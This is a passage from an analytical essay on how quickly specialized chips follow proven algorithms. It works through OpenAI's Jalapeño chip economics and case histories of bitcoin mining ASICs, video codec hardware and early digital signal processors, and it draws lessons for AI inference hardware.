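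Such an operator can therefore easily satisfy the first half of the two-for-two rule, but the second half is harder. OpenAI claims its Jalapeño chip does up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months*. If that held across the whole workload, one gigawatt of Jalapeño chips would replace 1.9 gigawatts of GPUs and save about $630 million a year in electricity, enough to repay a $725 million design in 14 months. If the true advantage were 1.2 times, the chips would save $140 million a year and take five years to repay the design, while GPUs improving at 29% a year would catch up in about nine months. The company would then have to make its money back through cheaper hardware.

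This reverses the situation Khazraee and colleagues described in 2017, when specialized chips had a huge technical advantage but it was unclear whether anyone had enough work to pay for designing one. The largest AI companies now have more than enough work, but their chips have to compete with GPUs that already contain much of the specialization.

Design cost still determines whether a chip is worth building when the buyer is small or the chip has a narrow use. A $725 million design adds $725 to the cost of each chip if a million are made, but about $36,000 if only 20,000 are made. A hospital group or a start-up with its own unusual model can't justify that, although it can rent chips that a larger company has designed. The large cloud companies seem willing to pay. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) describes reports that they will adopt 2 nm by 2027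 despite the expense.

For those companies, time is a more serious constraint than the design budget, and it may be easing. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño took nine months from design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up the work. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) describes the chip as about as large as the factory's equipment can print, so the nine months covered a full-size design. They did not include manufacturing, testing and installation. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) described chips running in OpenAI's labs. The published comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, but Jalapeño will face newer competitors by the time it is in wide use.

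A change of algorithm probably threatens Jalapeño less, since OpenAI describes it as built for current and future language models in general. Software accounts for 43% of the IBS cost estimate, and it also takes time and scarce engineers. An operator that runs a few models at enormous volume has an advantage in software over a chip seller, whose customers each bring their own programs.

Factory capacity affects how many chips a company gets more than it affects whether the company designs one. At $30,000 per wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from), $725 million would buy about 24,000 wafers. A new 2 nm factory costs about $28 billion, according to IBS estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, so even a company that can afford a design can't quickly add the capacity to make it. A shortage can strengthen the case for specialization,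 because a chip that does twice as much work per wafer doubles the work a company can get from a fixed allocation of wafers. But the company has to secure that allocation first, and GPU makers are bidding for the same wafers.

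## Case history: bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared ledger of payments without a bank. Miners compete by computer to add the next block of payments to the ledger, and the winner collects newly issued bitcoins and some fees. They went from home computers to purpose-built chips in four years. Their task suits specialized hardware almost perfectly, so this case probably shows roughly the most that specialization can achieve.

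### What the chips compute

A miner takes a short summary of the block, adds a number called a nonce and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. If the output falls below a threshold, the miner wins the block. Otherwise the miner changes the nonce and tries again, because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a low output to the right nonce. Each try is called a hash, and miners measure speed in billions (GH/s) or trillions (TH/s) of hashes per second.

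Taylor's (2017) history of mining hardware describes SHA-256 as 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, rotations and simple logic. Each round needs the result of the previous one, but different nonces can be hashed independently. A designer can therefore lay out the rounds as a pipeline, with a different nonce at each stage, and produce one finished hash every clock cycle. Rotating a number by a fixed amount on such a chip requires only crossed wires, with no computation.

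Manufacturers rate mining machines in joules per terahash (J/TH), which is the same as picojoules per hash. The Antminer S9, a 2016 machine from the Chinese company Bitmain, uses 98 J/TH, or 98 picojoules for a double hash of a few thousand operations. The simple processor in the video experiment used about 140 picojoules for a single instruction, though it was made with a much older manufacturing process. The S9 also saves energy by keeping data inside the pipeline. If each hash needed just one 640-picojoule access to DRAM, the machine would use about 7.5 times as much energy.

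A miner's expected income depends on its share of all the hashes computed worldwide. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, Bitcoin's software adjusts the threshold for a valid hash so that a new block appears roughly every 10 minutes, however much hardware is running. Miners can therefore calculate what a better chip is worth to them, and they don't have to find customers for its output.

This rule also means that cheaper hashes don't make bitcoins cheaper to produce. At launch, a block took about 4 billion hashes, which an ordinary computer could compute using a tiny fraction of a kilowatt-hour. By July 2017, a block took about 2⁷¹ hashes. Even if every miner had used an S9, computing them would have consumed around 64,000 kilowatt-hours.

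### The race to build an ASIC

Bitcoin's anonymous inventor published the design on 31 October 2008 and launched the system in January 2009. Early users mined on their own CPUs. Public software for GPU mining appeared in September and October 2010, and hobbyists were soon connecting five graphics cards to one cheap motherboard. Neumueller (2023) estimates in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that GPUs were about six times as efficient as CPUs.

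Open-source FPGA miners followed in June 2011. They cost more than GPUs of the same speed but used as little as a fifth of the energy, so by Taylor's estimate they broke even after a year or two. ASICs made many of them obsolete before then. Gizmodo describes an FPGA rig that went on sale for $2,000 in January 2013, a month before a cheaper ASIC machine with 60 times the computing power.

Early users organized and financed the first ASICs, as Taylor recounts in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (2013). Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, opened pre-orders in June 2012. It took in more than $250,000 in orders on the first day, about half the cost of its 65 nm masks. ASICMiner started in China the next month, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier, and raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. It sent its 130 nm design to the factory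 soon after 22 September, posted photographs of the chip on 28 December and had machines running by mid-February 2013. A third company, Avalon, delivered a 110 nm machine to its first customer on 30 January 2013.

Butterfly Labs was the first to announce its chip but the last to deliver. It had aimed to ship in November 2012, but the chip drew four to eight times the planned power, and the company had to redesign all its machines. The smallest model needed two chips instead of one to reach the advertised speed. The company took nearly a year to clear its backlog.

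Late delivery was ruinous for customers because everyone else was adding hardware. On average, difficulty rose 13.7% every two weeks, which cut a machine's income in bitcoins correspondingly. If a machine earns *E* in its first two weeks, then:

lifetime income = *E* × (1 + 1/1.137 + 1/1.137² + …) ≈ 8.3*E*

Taylor calculates that a machine produces 56.7% of its expected bitcoins in the first three months and another 24.6% in the next three, so a customer whose machine came six months late had lost 81% of them. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Butterfly Labs had delivered machines too late to be useful, or not at all. According to JD Supra, more than 20,000 customers never received their machines, and the agency also alleged that Butterfly Labs had mined with customers' machines before shipping them.

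Investors nevertheless rushed in once the first ASICs had succeeded. Taylor counted more than 37 ASIC projects by 2017. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* dates the first 55 nm chip to June 2013, a 28 nm chip to October 2013 and a 20 nm chip to June 2014, and also lists many cancelled projects. Mining chips had reached 16 nm, then the most advanced node, by mid-2015.

A newer node didn't guarantee success. BitFury's carefully designed 55 nm chip used 0.8 watts per GH/s, while the first 28 nm machines from three competitors used more than 1.1. Two of those competitors, HashFast and CoinTerra, went out of business, partly because BitFury had several months to deploy its chips before theirs arrived.

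### How far the cost fell

Specifications and prices for individual machines allow a comparison across the stages:

| Hardware | Stage began | Energy (J/TH) | Purchase price per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 GPU, 28 nm | Autumn 2010 | 296,000 | $667 |
| Four-chip FPGA board | June 2011 | 45,000 | $1,233 |
| ASICMiner chip, 130 nm | January 2013 | 7,600 | $152 |
| BitFury chip, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | 800 | – |
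| Antminer S9, 16 nm | 2016 | 98 | $0.16 |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | 2026 | 9.5 | $0.02 |

The GPU cost $450 and ran at 0.675 GH/s on about 200 watts. The S9 cost $2,100 and ran at 13,500 GH/s on 1,323 watts. Between the two, the hardware price per hash fell about 4,300-fold and the energy per hash about 3,000-fold. Taylor says BitFury's best 16 nm machines are 8,000 times as efficient as GPU miners. He must be assuming a less efficient GPU than the 7970, because he gives a 40-fold gain from the 7970 to the 130 nm ASIC and a 100-fold gain from there to 16 nm, which multiply to only 4,000.

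The move from the GPU to the first ASIC cut energy use 40-fold but the purchase price only 4.4-fold. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, buying 1 GH/s of capacity and running it for a year cost about $1,186 on the GPU and $165 on the ASICMiner chip, a sevenfold saving. The saving also depended on how much the seller charged. Avalon first sold a 66 GH/s machine for $1,299, a 33-fold saving over the GPU across the year. By late March 2013 it was charging $5,500 for the same model, which reduced the saving to 12-fold. Bitcoin's price was rising fast and the machines sold out almost immediately, so Avalon could keep more of the gain.

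The factor of 40 understates how much specialization cut energy use, because it compares a 130 nm ASIC with a 28 nm GPU. The first 28 nm ASICs used a little over 1.1 watts per GH/s, and later ones used 0.7, making them 270 to 420 times as efficient as the GPU on the same node. The comparable figure for video encoding was about 50. Hashing gained more because its operations are simple, it needs almost no memory, and the GPU had no circuits designed for it.

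Some trade reports overstate the efficiency of the first bitcoin ASICs, which makes later progress look smaller. TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain's S23 Rollout* (2025) puts the first one at 1,200 J/TH. That is too low, because Taylor's specifications give about 7,600 J/TH for ASICMiner's chip, 9,100 for Avalon's machine and at least 6,000 for Butterfly Labs'. The 1,200 figure fits the 28 nm machines that appeared at the end of 2013. The improvement to the S23 is 126-fold from 1,200 J/TH and about 800-fold from 7,600.

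### Catching up with the newest factories

Energy per hash fell 77-fold in about three and a half years from ASICMiner's chip to the S9, or by a factor of 3.5 per year. It then fell about tenfold in the ten years from the S9 to the S23, or by a factor of 1.26 per year.

Mining ASICs improved quickly at first mostly because they started on old manufacturing technology. The first ones used a 130 nm process, which the leading chipmakers were using around 2001, so they were more than a decade behind. Their makers had little money, and masks for old nodes were cheap. Once mining revenue could pay for better masks, the makers caught up on about 14 years of manufacturing progress in two and a half years.

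Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a 307-fold gain in mining ASICs' speed per unit of chip area to better transistors, and only a 1.7-fold gain to better design. Their data run from late 2012 to mid-2016, so the transistor gain was about fivefold a year. It would have been 1.5-fold a year if spread over the 14 years the rest of the industry took. Better design contributed about 1.16-fold a year on average, but nothing in the last two years of the data.

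Chip design's contribution to energy efficiency fell for a time. Bitcoin ASICs went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, and designers had little time to refine one chip before they began the next. Improvements to the algorithm added very little. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention one, ASICBoost, which reorganizes the calculation and gave a one-time gain of 20%.

A return of 1.7 for speed per area leaves out some useful engineering. A designer can save energy by lowering a chip's voltage and accepting a slower clock, but making up the lost speed requires more chips and so more silicon. According to Bitcoin Wiki, BitFury introduced a 28 nm chip in February 2015 that used 200 J/TH, by the company's own figure. The first 28 nm machines, 16 months earlier, had used more than 1,100 J/TH. Lower voltage probably explains much of that fivefold gain, which would be no gain, or even a loss, if measured in hashes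 per square millimetre.

The late start also shifted some of the gain from the one-time switch to ASICs to the period after it. If the first ASIC had used 28 nm, the one-time energy gain would have been about 270-fold instead of 40-fold, and the later gain up to the S9 about 11-fold instead of 77-fold, for the same total. The later gain came mostly from adopting improvements that GPU makers already had, so a forecaster who saw only the actual figures might overestimate how quickly specialized chips keep improving after they arrive.

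### Progress since 2016

By the time of the S9, miners had to wait for new process nodes like everyone else. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) says the most advanced mining chips had reached 3 nm by 2024. Bitmain announced the S23 Hydro at 9.7 J/TH, and its *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) gives 5,510 watts for 580 TH/s, or 9.5 J/TH. A competing machine from Bitdeer, which ASIC Miner Value's *Miner Comparison* dates to May 2026, is about as efficient, at 9.45 J/TH.

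The annual rate depends slightly on the S9's date. Neumueller calls it Bitmain's flagship of 2016, but Bitcoin Wiki dates its chip to May 2017, which would raise the later gain from 1.26 to about 1.31 times a year. Machines in use have improved at a similar pace. Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that the industry averaged 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, 24% better than a year before. It also reports that manufacturers were aiming for as little as 5.5 J/TH in their next machines, but the 2026 models use far more.

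Hardware prices have fallen at roughly the same rate as energy use. ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S23 Hyd (580Th/s)* lists the S23 at $11,980, or about $21 per TH/s, compared with $156 per TH/s for the S9 in 2017. The price per TH/s fell by a factor of 7.5, or about 1.28 a year. This estimate is rough because sellers charge more for mining machines when bitcoin is expensive. Delays still occur. Simple Mining, which sells and hosts the machines, says the first S23 batches were postponed several times.

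Slower progress has made older machines useful for longer. Neumueller notes that academic estimates of a mining machine's working life tend to be a year and a half or less, while the industry expects three to five years. The longer working life fits the catch-up formula in the previous section, with newer ASICs substituted for general chips.

### Lag and gains

The date at which mining proved its commercial value is a matter of judgement, but April 2011 is a reasonable starting point. Until late 2012, miners received 50 bitcoins per block, or about 7,200 a day worldwide. At the July 2010 price of $0.08, that was $576 a day, and Butterfly Labs' masks would have cost more than two years of that income. When the price reached $1 in April 2011, they would have cost about 70 days of it.

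| Starting point | Years to the first ASIC in January 2013 |
|---|---|
| Publication, October 2008 | 4.2 |
| Working system, January 2009 | 4.0 |
| Price of $0.08, July 2010 | 2.5 |
| Price of $1, April 2011 | 1.8 |

The lag was about 1.8 years, and engineering took up less than half of it. ASICMiner went from founding to working machines in a little over seven months, on a budget smaller than one engineer's salary at many chip companies today. Designers could move that fast because even a crude 130 nm design beat every GPU, so a working chip was enough.

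The actual one-time gain in energy efficiency was 40-fold, but with the process node held constant it would have been 270- to 420-fold. The one-time gain in total cost over a year was 7- to 33-fold, depending on the seller's price. Later gains were about 3.5-fold a year while the ASICs were catching up and have been about 1.26-fold a year since.

### Comparison with AI inference

AI inference shares the financial conditions that made mining chips appear so quickly. Demand is huge and concentrated in one kind of computation, and operators can estimate what a cheaper chip would save. Like the miners, some large AI companies design chips for their own data centres. Taylor points out that this lets an operator start using a chip sooner, because it doesn't have to package, ship and support the chip for outside customers. The lag of under two years therefore seems a plausible guide for AI, although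 an AI chip needs far more software and a much more complicated design.

Bitcoin mining's efficiency gains are a worse guide to AI inference, because a new AI ASIC competes with GPUs that already contain much of the specialization and use recent process nodes. This rules out a repeat of mining's jump from 130 nm to 16 nm. Language models also have to fetch billions of weights from memory, whereas a hash needs no outside memory. For improvements in the chip alone, 1.26 times a year is a more realistic precedent than 3.5 times, though AI designers may have more room for new ideas than miners did.

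Because bitcoin's hash function is fixed, a better one can't make a mining ASIC useless, but miners also can't reduce the number of hashes that a given difficulty requires. AI developers can reduce the number of operations per task, which could make inference costs fall much faster than mining costs have since 2016. However, a very specialised chip may not suit the next model. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) describes mining companies turning their power supplies over to AI data centres as mining profits shrink. The electricity connections are valuable to an AI company, but the mining chips can only compute hashes.

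Bitcoin mining and AI inference differ even more in how fast supply can grow. In February 2013, ASICMiner planned to install 800 boards with 64 chips each, for a total of about 17 TH/s. The entire Bitcoin network had only about 23 TH/s at the end of 2012, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Based on the chip's dimensions, ASICMiner's order needed about 1.1 square metres of silicon, or a few dozen 200-millimetre wafers from an old production line. The network's hashing power grew about 430-fold in 2013. An AI company can't expand world inference capacity nearly that fast, because existing data centres already use gigawatts and the company has to buy its wafers from the newest factories.

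## Case history: video codecs

The video industry adopts a new compression method every five to ten years, and much of the hardware that has to run it is in viewers' phones and televisions. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, have the advantage of buying chips for a calculation that never changes and running them on their own premises.

A video codec has an encoder, which compresses video, and a decoder, which turns the compressed video back into pictures. The encoder's job is much harder because the decoder only follows the encoder's instructions for rebuilding each block. To find those instructions, the encoder runs the block search from the H.264 experiment, compares block sizes and ways of storing the differences, and picks the combination with the best trade-off between picture quality and number of bits. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) reports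 that encoding often takes many orders of magnitude longer than decoding. Google's software often took more than an hour of processor time to encode five seconds of 4K video in the VP9 format, or over 720 seconds of processor time per second of video.

### From standard to first chip

A codec standard specifies only the decoder. An encoder can use any method to search for a good encoding, as long as a standard decoder can read the result. Chip designers can therefore build decoders to a fixed specification, while encoders can keep improving for years, which benefits every device already sold.

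Designers don't have to wait for the final text either. The Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia), an industry group that includes Google, Netflix and Apple, published its newest codec, AV2, in 2026. AOMedia's *AV2* (2026) explains that the working group had released a preview containing all the coding tools so that hardware teams could start early.

The companies that sponsor a codec are often its largest users, and they measure its compression before they publish it, so the date the standard was finished is a reasonable proxy for when its commercial value was proven. Most of the decoding dates below come from Streaming Learning Center's *How Fast Will AV2 Deploy?* (2026). Its author, the codec consultant Jan Ozer, also works for a maker of encoder chips.

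| Codec | Standard finished | First televisions or set-top boxes with hardware decoding | Lag | Purpose-built encoding chips at a large video company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 | 2003 | – | – | Google, by about the end of 2019 |
| HEVC | January 2013 | 2014 | about 1 year | – |
| VP9 | Mid-2013 | 2015 | about 2 years | Google, by about the end of 2019 |
| AV1 | March 2018 | Mid-2020 | about 2 years | Meta, by about 2023 |
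| AV2 | May 2026 | Licensed designs only, as of mid-2026 | – | – |

The decoding lags are close to the 1.8 years for bitcoin. They are slightly longer than the time engineers needed, because a chip has to exist before a television maker can use it in a product. The Google date is the latest plausible one, since a paper from April 2021 charts well over a year of results after launch.

Hardware decoder designs for AV2 were available almost as soon as the standard was finished in May 2026. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Chips&Media Completes Development of Next-Gen 'AV2' HW Decoder IP* reports that Chips&Media's design was ready for customers that month. Allegro DVT (2026), another design firm, had delivered its decoder to three customers by 16 June. Chip makers license these designs and fit them into larger chips, so manufacturing and product design are still to come. When AOMedia launched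 AV1, it forecast one year to silicon and two years to consumer devices, but AV1 took longer.

### Waiting for people to replace their devices

With MPEG-2, the codec of DVDs and early digital television, broadcasters could send one format because every receiver supported it. An internet video service has to support whatever devices its viewers own. Adding a codec means encoding and storing another copy of each video, which isn't worth the expense until enough devices can play it. Streaming Learning Center cites an estimate that the codec must reach around 30% of the potential audience, and says this normally takes four to six years after the standard is finished.

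HEVC was the quickest. It arrived just as manufacturers wanted to sell 4K televisions. Chips that supported it took about a year, and Netflix was streaming 4K in HEVC by April 2014, 15 months after the standard. Support still took most of a decade to spread across devices. Streaming Learning Center quotes a projection that 57.5% of devices could play HEVC in 2019 and 90.4% in 2023.

AV1 support is much more common in new televisions than in phones. *Netflix Says AV1 Codec Now Powers 30% of Netflix VOD Streaming* (Streaming Media Blog, 2025) reports that 88% of the televisions, set-top boxes and streaming sticks submitted to Netflix for certification between 2021 and 2025 supported AV1. Apple took about five years to add AV1 hardware to its phones, and *Software Decoding and the Future of Mobile Video* (Streaming Media, 2025) estimates that the percentage of all phones with such hardware was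 still in the low to mid teens in 2025.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a share *s* of new phones has the decoder and people keep a phone for *L* years, then *n* years after it first appears:

share of phones in use = *s* × *n* / *L*, levelling off at *s* when *n* = *L*

Meta's *Video Streaming with the AV1 Video Codec in Mobile Devices* (2025) notes that phone makers put AV1 decoders only in higher-tier models, while low- and mid-tier models make up about 75% of sales. The share of new phones sold with a decoder, *s*, is therefore at most about 25%. If phones last four years, at most about 12.5% of phones in use have a decoder two years after the first models with one go on sale, and that share can't pass about 25% until cheaper phones include one too.

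*Video Decoding on Mobile Devices* (2026), by an engineer who had recently retired from Meta, reports that AV1 made up more than 70% of the video data Meta delivered by late 2025, although only about 10% of the world's mobile devices had a hardware decoder. The rest decoded it in software. His team tested phones and sorted them by what they could handle, which mattered because nearly half of viewing was on devices that cost under $100. Better software on general processors thus brought the algorithm into wide use before most devices had the specialized chip. Software decoding does use more battery, and a cheap phone may have to play video at a lower resolution.

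A finished standard and a good design don't guarantee adoption. VVC, a rival codec from July 2020, compresses slightly better than AV1, but almost six years later few if any televisions outside Brazil could decode it. Ozer argues that fast adoption needs an outside incentive. For HEVC, the incentive was 4K televisions. H.264 let publishers reach iPhones and other devices without Flash, and YouTube offered 4K only to devices that supported its preferred codecs. Ozer sees no comparable incentive for AV2 and expects it to reach browsers within about a year but phones and televisions much later. In contrast, 88% of AOMedia's members plan to adopt AV2 within two years. I put more weight on Ozer's view because in similar surveys about AV1, planned use far exceeded actual use five years in a row.

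Most AI inference runs in data centres, where one company decides when to replace the hardware, which can make replacement much quicker. Google's video chip, for example, handled half of the main upload workload at launch and all of it by the seventh month. Replacement would be slower for a model that has to run on a phone or inside a household robot.

### Google's video coding unit

YouTube receives several hundred hours of video every minute and has to convert each upload into a range of resolutions, from 144 lines up to the original, in more than one format. VP9 files are smaller than H.264 files of the same quality, but encoding them in software typically took six to eight times as long. Google's engineers also expected little speedup from newer general-purpose processors, because progress in those had slowed. The volume of work was easily large enough to satisfy the two-for-two rule.

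Encoding chips reached Google's data centres about 16 years after the H.264 standard and 6 years after VP9. Phones had long contained hardware encoders, but these were designed to save power, even if that meant worse compression. File size matters far more to a service that sends one file to millions of people. The encoder is also the part of a codec that keeps changing, so a company that builds it into a chip too early misses later improvements.

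Google put only the compute-intensive and stable parts of video coding into the chip, called a video coding unit (VCU). Each chip has ten encoder cores and three decoder cores. An encoder core can process 4K video in real time at up to 60 frames a second. Software on the host machine still schedules the work and performs rate control, which decides how many bits each frame gets.

Memory bandwidth was the tightest constraint, as it often is for AI chips. To find matching blocks, a core keeps a window of 768 by 192 pixels from the earlier frame in on-chip memory, so for VP9 it loads each pixel from DRAM at most twice per frame. Lossless compression circuits cut the bandwidth needed to read stored frames by about half. With both savings, ten cores and their decoders need 27 to 37 gigabytes a second, and the chip's memory supplies about 36.

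The team wrote the encoder core in C++ and used a tool to translate it into circuits. This took five to ten times less code than writing it in the usual hardware language. They could also run the design as ordinary software on Google's servers, and they found over 99% of the functional bugs that way. The first chips back from the factory were good enough to use at scale.

Ranganathan and colleagues compared the chip with a server containing two Intel Skylake processors and with the same kind of server plus four Nvidia T4 GPUs. They measured how many millions of pixels each system encoded per second on 15 public test videos. Their total cost of ownership covers three years of operation.

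| Machine | H.264 throughput | VP9 throughput | H.264 work per unit of total cost | VP9 work per unit of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skylake processors | 714 | 154 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With four T4 GPUs | 2,484 | – | 1.5 | – |
| With 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| With 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0 | 33.3 |

The production machine with 20 VCUs was 21 times as fast as the processors on H.264 and 99 times as fast on VP9. Dividing these speedups by the gains in speed per unit of cost shows that the machine cost about three times as much to own. Energy efficiency improved 6.7-fold on H.264 and 68.9-fold on VP9, though part of the VP9 gain came from decoding each video once and producing all its resolutions together.

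The gain over the GPUs is much smaller. Per unit of cost, the VCU machine did 2.9 times as much H.264 work as the GPU machine with the same number of cards, and the denser production version did 4.7 times as much. Some GPUs already contain a few encoding circuits, and GPU buyers also pay for many features that video doesn't use. The comparison with GPUs is closer than the 33-fold figure to the position of a new AI chip today.

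The published gains are less exact than they look. Google kept its cost method confidential, and the machines used different manufacturing processes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the chip's design and how much from the process used to make it. At first, the chip also needed more bits than the software encoder for the same measured quality, 11.5% more for H.264 and 18% more for VP9. Google then improved the rate-control software, and within about 16 months of launch the chip's files were smaller than the software encoder's. Google could keep improving chips it had already installed because it had left rate control programmable.

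### What the cheaper encoding bought

Before the VCU chip, Google made VP9 versions only of its most popular videos, using spare processor time after the upload. With the chip, it could produce both H.264 and VP9 as each video arrived. For live streams, software took about 10 seconds to encode a 2-second piece of 1080p video, so Google had to encode five or six pieces at once and delay the stream. One VCU could encode the stream in real time, with a delay of about 5 seconds from camera to viewer. Stadia, Google's cloud gaming service at the time, used the chips to send 4K games at 60 frames a second over a 35-megabit connection.

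SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Google's video chips (VCUs) do the VP9 work of more than 10 million Intel processors and have saved billions of dollars. The processor figure is plausible. In Google's test, one VCU matched about ten Skylake processors, so the figure implies roughly a million VCUs in 50,000 machines, and Ranganathan and colleagues already described data from tens of thousands of servers. But Google would never have bought 10 million processors for this. At the old cost it left most videos in H.264, and much of the estimated saving is for work that nobody did before.

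The test results allow a rough estimate of what happened to the bill for an ordinary upload. Suppose it used to get only an H.264 version, at a cost of 1. On the VCU, that version costs 1/7. A VP9 version costs 4.6 times as much as H.264 on processors but 33.3 times less on the VCU, which also comes to about 1/7:

new cost = 1/7.0 + 4.6/33.3 ≈ 0.28

The cost of VP9 encoding fell 33-fold, but the cost per video fell only about 3.6-fold because Google used the rest of the savings to make a second, smaller file for each video. That file saves network capacity every time someone watches it.

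Meta then announced its own chip, the Meta Scalable Video Processor, in 2023. According to Converge Digest, it can convert 4K video at 60 frames a second at standard quality but only 15 at the highest quality. Meta planned to move most of its stable, mature video work onto the chip and keep software for jobs that need special treatment or much better quality. Streaming Media's *How Meta Transcodes Video in the Cloud* describes the chip's role in the first conversion after an upload, when friends and family are waiting. SemiAnalysis says that a second generation added AV1, and that Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño, helped design both Meta's chips and Google's first two generations.

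### Decoder chips after the first one

Video decoders also show how specialized chips improve after the first ones are built. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 12 decoder ASICs published between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels per second as the 2006 chip, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many per joule. Speed therefore grew by a factor of about 1.46 a year over 11 years, and efficiency by about 1.42 a year over 10 years.

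Almost none of this improvement came from better specialization. The 2006 chip used a 180 nm process, while the later ones used 40 nm and 28 nm. The fastest chip had about 36 times as many transistors as the 2006 chip, so pixels per second per transistor rose only 1.8 times, which faster clocks could explain. For the best chips, the specialization return was below one.

That result probably understates the designers' contribution a little, because it counts every pixel as the same amount of work, and newer codecs need more computation per pixel. If a later chip decodes a codec that takes twice as much work per pixel, a measured return of 0.9 corresponds to 1.8 in useful operations. Even then, the design contributed far less than the transistors did, as with mining chips.

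### More computation per frame

Codec designers make files smaller by giving the encoder more options to try, and cheaper hardware makes that affordable. In the tests by Streaming Media, VVC produced files about 7.6% smaller than AV1's at the same quality, but encoding took about 4.5 times as long and playback on older computers needed 2 to 2.5 times as much processing. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the audience:

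break-even views = extra encoding cost / delivery cost saved per view

In Streaming Media's example, encoding an hour of video costs $45 in VVC and $10 in AV1. The VVC file is smaller, which saves about $0.0012 per view, so the extra $35 pays for itself after roughly 29,000 views. The same tradeoff explains why YouTube was willing to encode its most popular videos in AV1 when AV1 encoding took hundreds of times longer than VP9 encoding.

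AV2 continues the pattern. AOMedia reports files about 30% smaller than AV1's at equal measured quality, while Ozer notes that early software decoders need substantially more computation. The cost of processing a frame therefore falls faster with a fixed codec than with whichever codec companies currently prefer. The same difference appears in AI because reasoning models produce longer answers.

Old codecs remain in use long after better ones exist. AV1 carried almost a third of Netflix viewing in late 2025, but TVBEurope's *Netflix: AV1 powers 30 per cent of all viewing* reports that H.264 still carried the majority, 22 years after it was standardized.

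## Case history: digital signal processors

A digital signal processor (DSP) is a programmable chip for arithmetic on a stream of measurements, such as sound or radio signals. Bitcoin miners and television makers had specialized chips within about two years of a proven algorithm. Specialized chips for digital signal processing took much longer, because the mathematics existed well before anyone could afford enough transistors to run it.

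### Keeping pace with a signal

Most of this arithmetic repeats one operation: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A common type of filter calculates each output *y* from the last *n* samples of the signal, *x*:

*y*(*k*) = *c*(0)*x*(*k*) + *c*(1)*x*(*k* − 1) + … + *c*(*n* − 1)*x*(*k* − *n* + 1)

The coefficients *c* determine which frequencies get through the filter. Four coefficients of 1/4, for example, average the last four samples and smooth out rapid changes. More coefficients give a sharper filter, but each requires another multiply-and-add for every sample. The matrix multiplications in a neural network also consist of multiply-and-adds.

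A telephone system samples speech every 125 microseconds, and the processor has to finish with one sample before the next arrives. Bell Labs' first single-chip processor, the DSP-1, did 1.25 million multiply-and-adds a second, according to *DSPs*, a history by Hays, who later designed such chips there. That is 156 per sample. If a filter needs 200, the chip takes 77 seconds to process a 60-second call and falls further behind the longer the call lasts. A chip that can do 200 per sample keeps up, and any extra speed is useful only for handling a second call or running a better algorithm.

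The threshold depends on the signal. Texas Instruments' TMS32010, from the early 1980s, did 2.5 million multiply-and-adds a second:

| Signal | Samples per second | Multiply-and-adds available per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor | 30 | 83,000 |
| Telephone speech | 8,000 | 312 |
| Compact disc, two channels | 88,200 | 28 |

A signal processor also has to meet a deadline for every sample, which a high average speed doesn't guarantee. A desktop processor sometimes waits hundreds of cycles for data that isn't in its on-chip memory, and a single wait can make it miss a sample. Some AI inference has similar deadlines, such as holding a spoken conversation or controlling a moving robot, but an agent that looks for a proof overnight is useful even if it is slow.

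### The first chips

Texas Instruments announced Speak & Spell, a toy that pronounced words for children to spell, on 11 June 1978. It could store more than 100 seconds of speech, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 11th*. At the telephone network's standard 64,000 bits a second, 100 seconds would have taken 6.4 million bits of memory. The toy instead used linear predictive coding, which stores settings for a simple model of the human vocal tract. Its chip generated a buzz or a hiss and filtered it into speech.

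Gene Frantz, one of the toy's four designers, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* that they used a slow, old manufacturing process because the better one was too expensive for a consumer product. The toy sold for $50, according to Smarter MSP. Oppenheim (2012), in *Algorithm Kings*, credits the toy with bringing signal processing to the mass market before the compact disc did.

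Programmable chips arrived at about the same time, though the sources disagree on some dates. Computer History Museum's *1979* dates Intel's 2920 to 1979. Hays says the chip had no hardware multiplier and soon faded from the market. The museum dates AT&T's DSP-1 to May 1979, but Hays says the design went to the factory late that year. EEJournal notes that AT&T never sold the DSP-1 to outsiders. NEC's µPD7720 followed in 1980 and sold well.

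Texas Instruments' own documents give two launch dates for the TMS32010. A company timeline gives 1982, but the data sheet *TMS320C1x Digital Signal Processors* (1987) gives 1983. The engineers presented the design at a conference in 1982, so 1983 is probably when customers could first buy it.

### The gain from a single chip

Engineers first built digital signal processors from separate parts. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Single-chip digital signal processor (NEC)* (2019) says that a fast 16-bit multiplier alone used nearly 10 watts and cost tens of thousands of yen. NEC's entire chip, including memory, used 1 watt or less. The multiplier took 200 nanoseconds per multiplication and the chip took 250, so the energy per multiplication fell from about 2 microjoules to at most 0.25. This is a one-time gain of at least eightfold, even without counting the rest of the older system.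 The museum gives no price for the NEC chip, so the change in cost is unknown.

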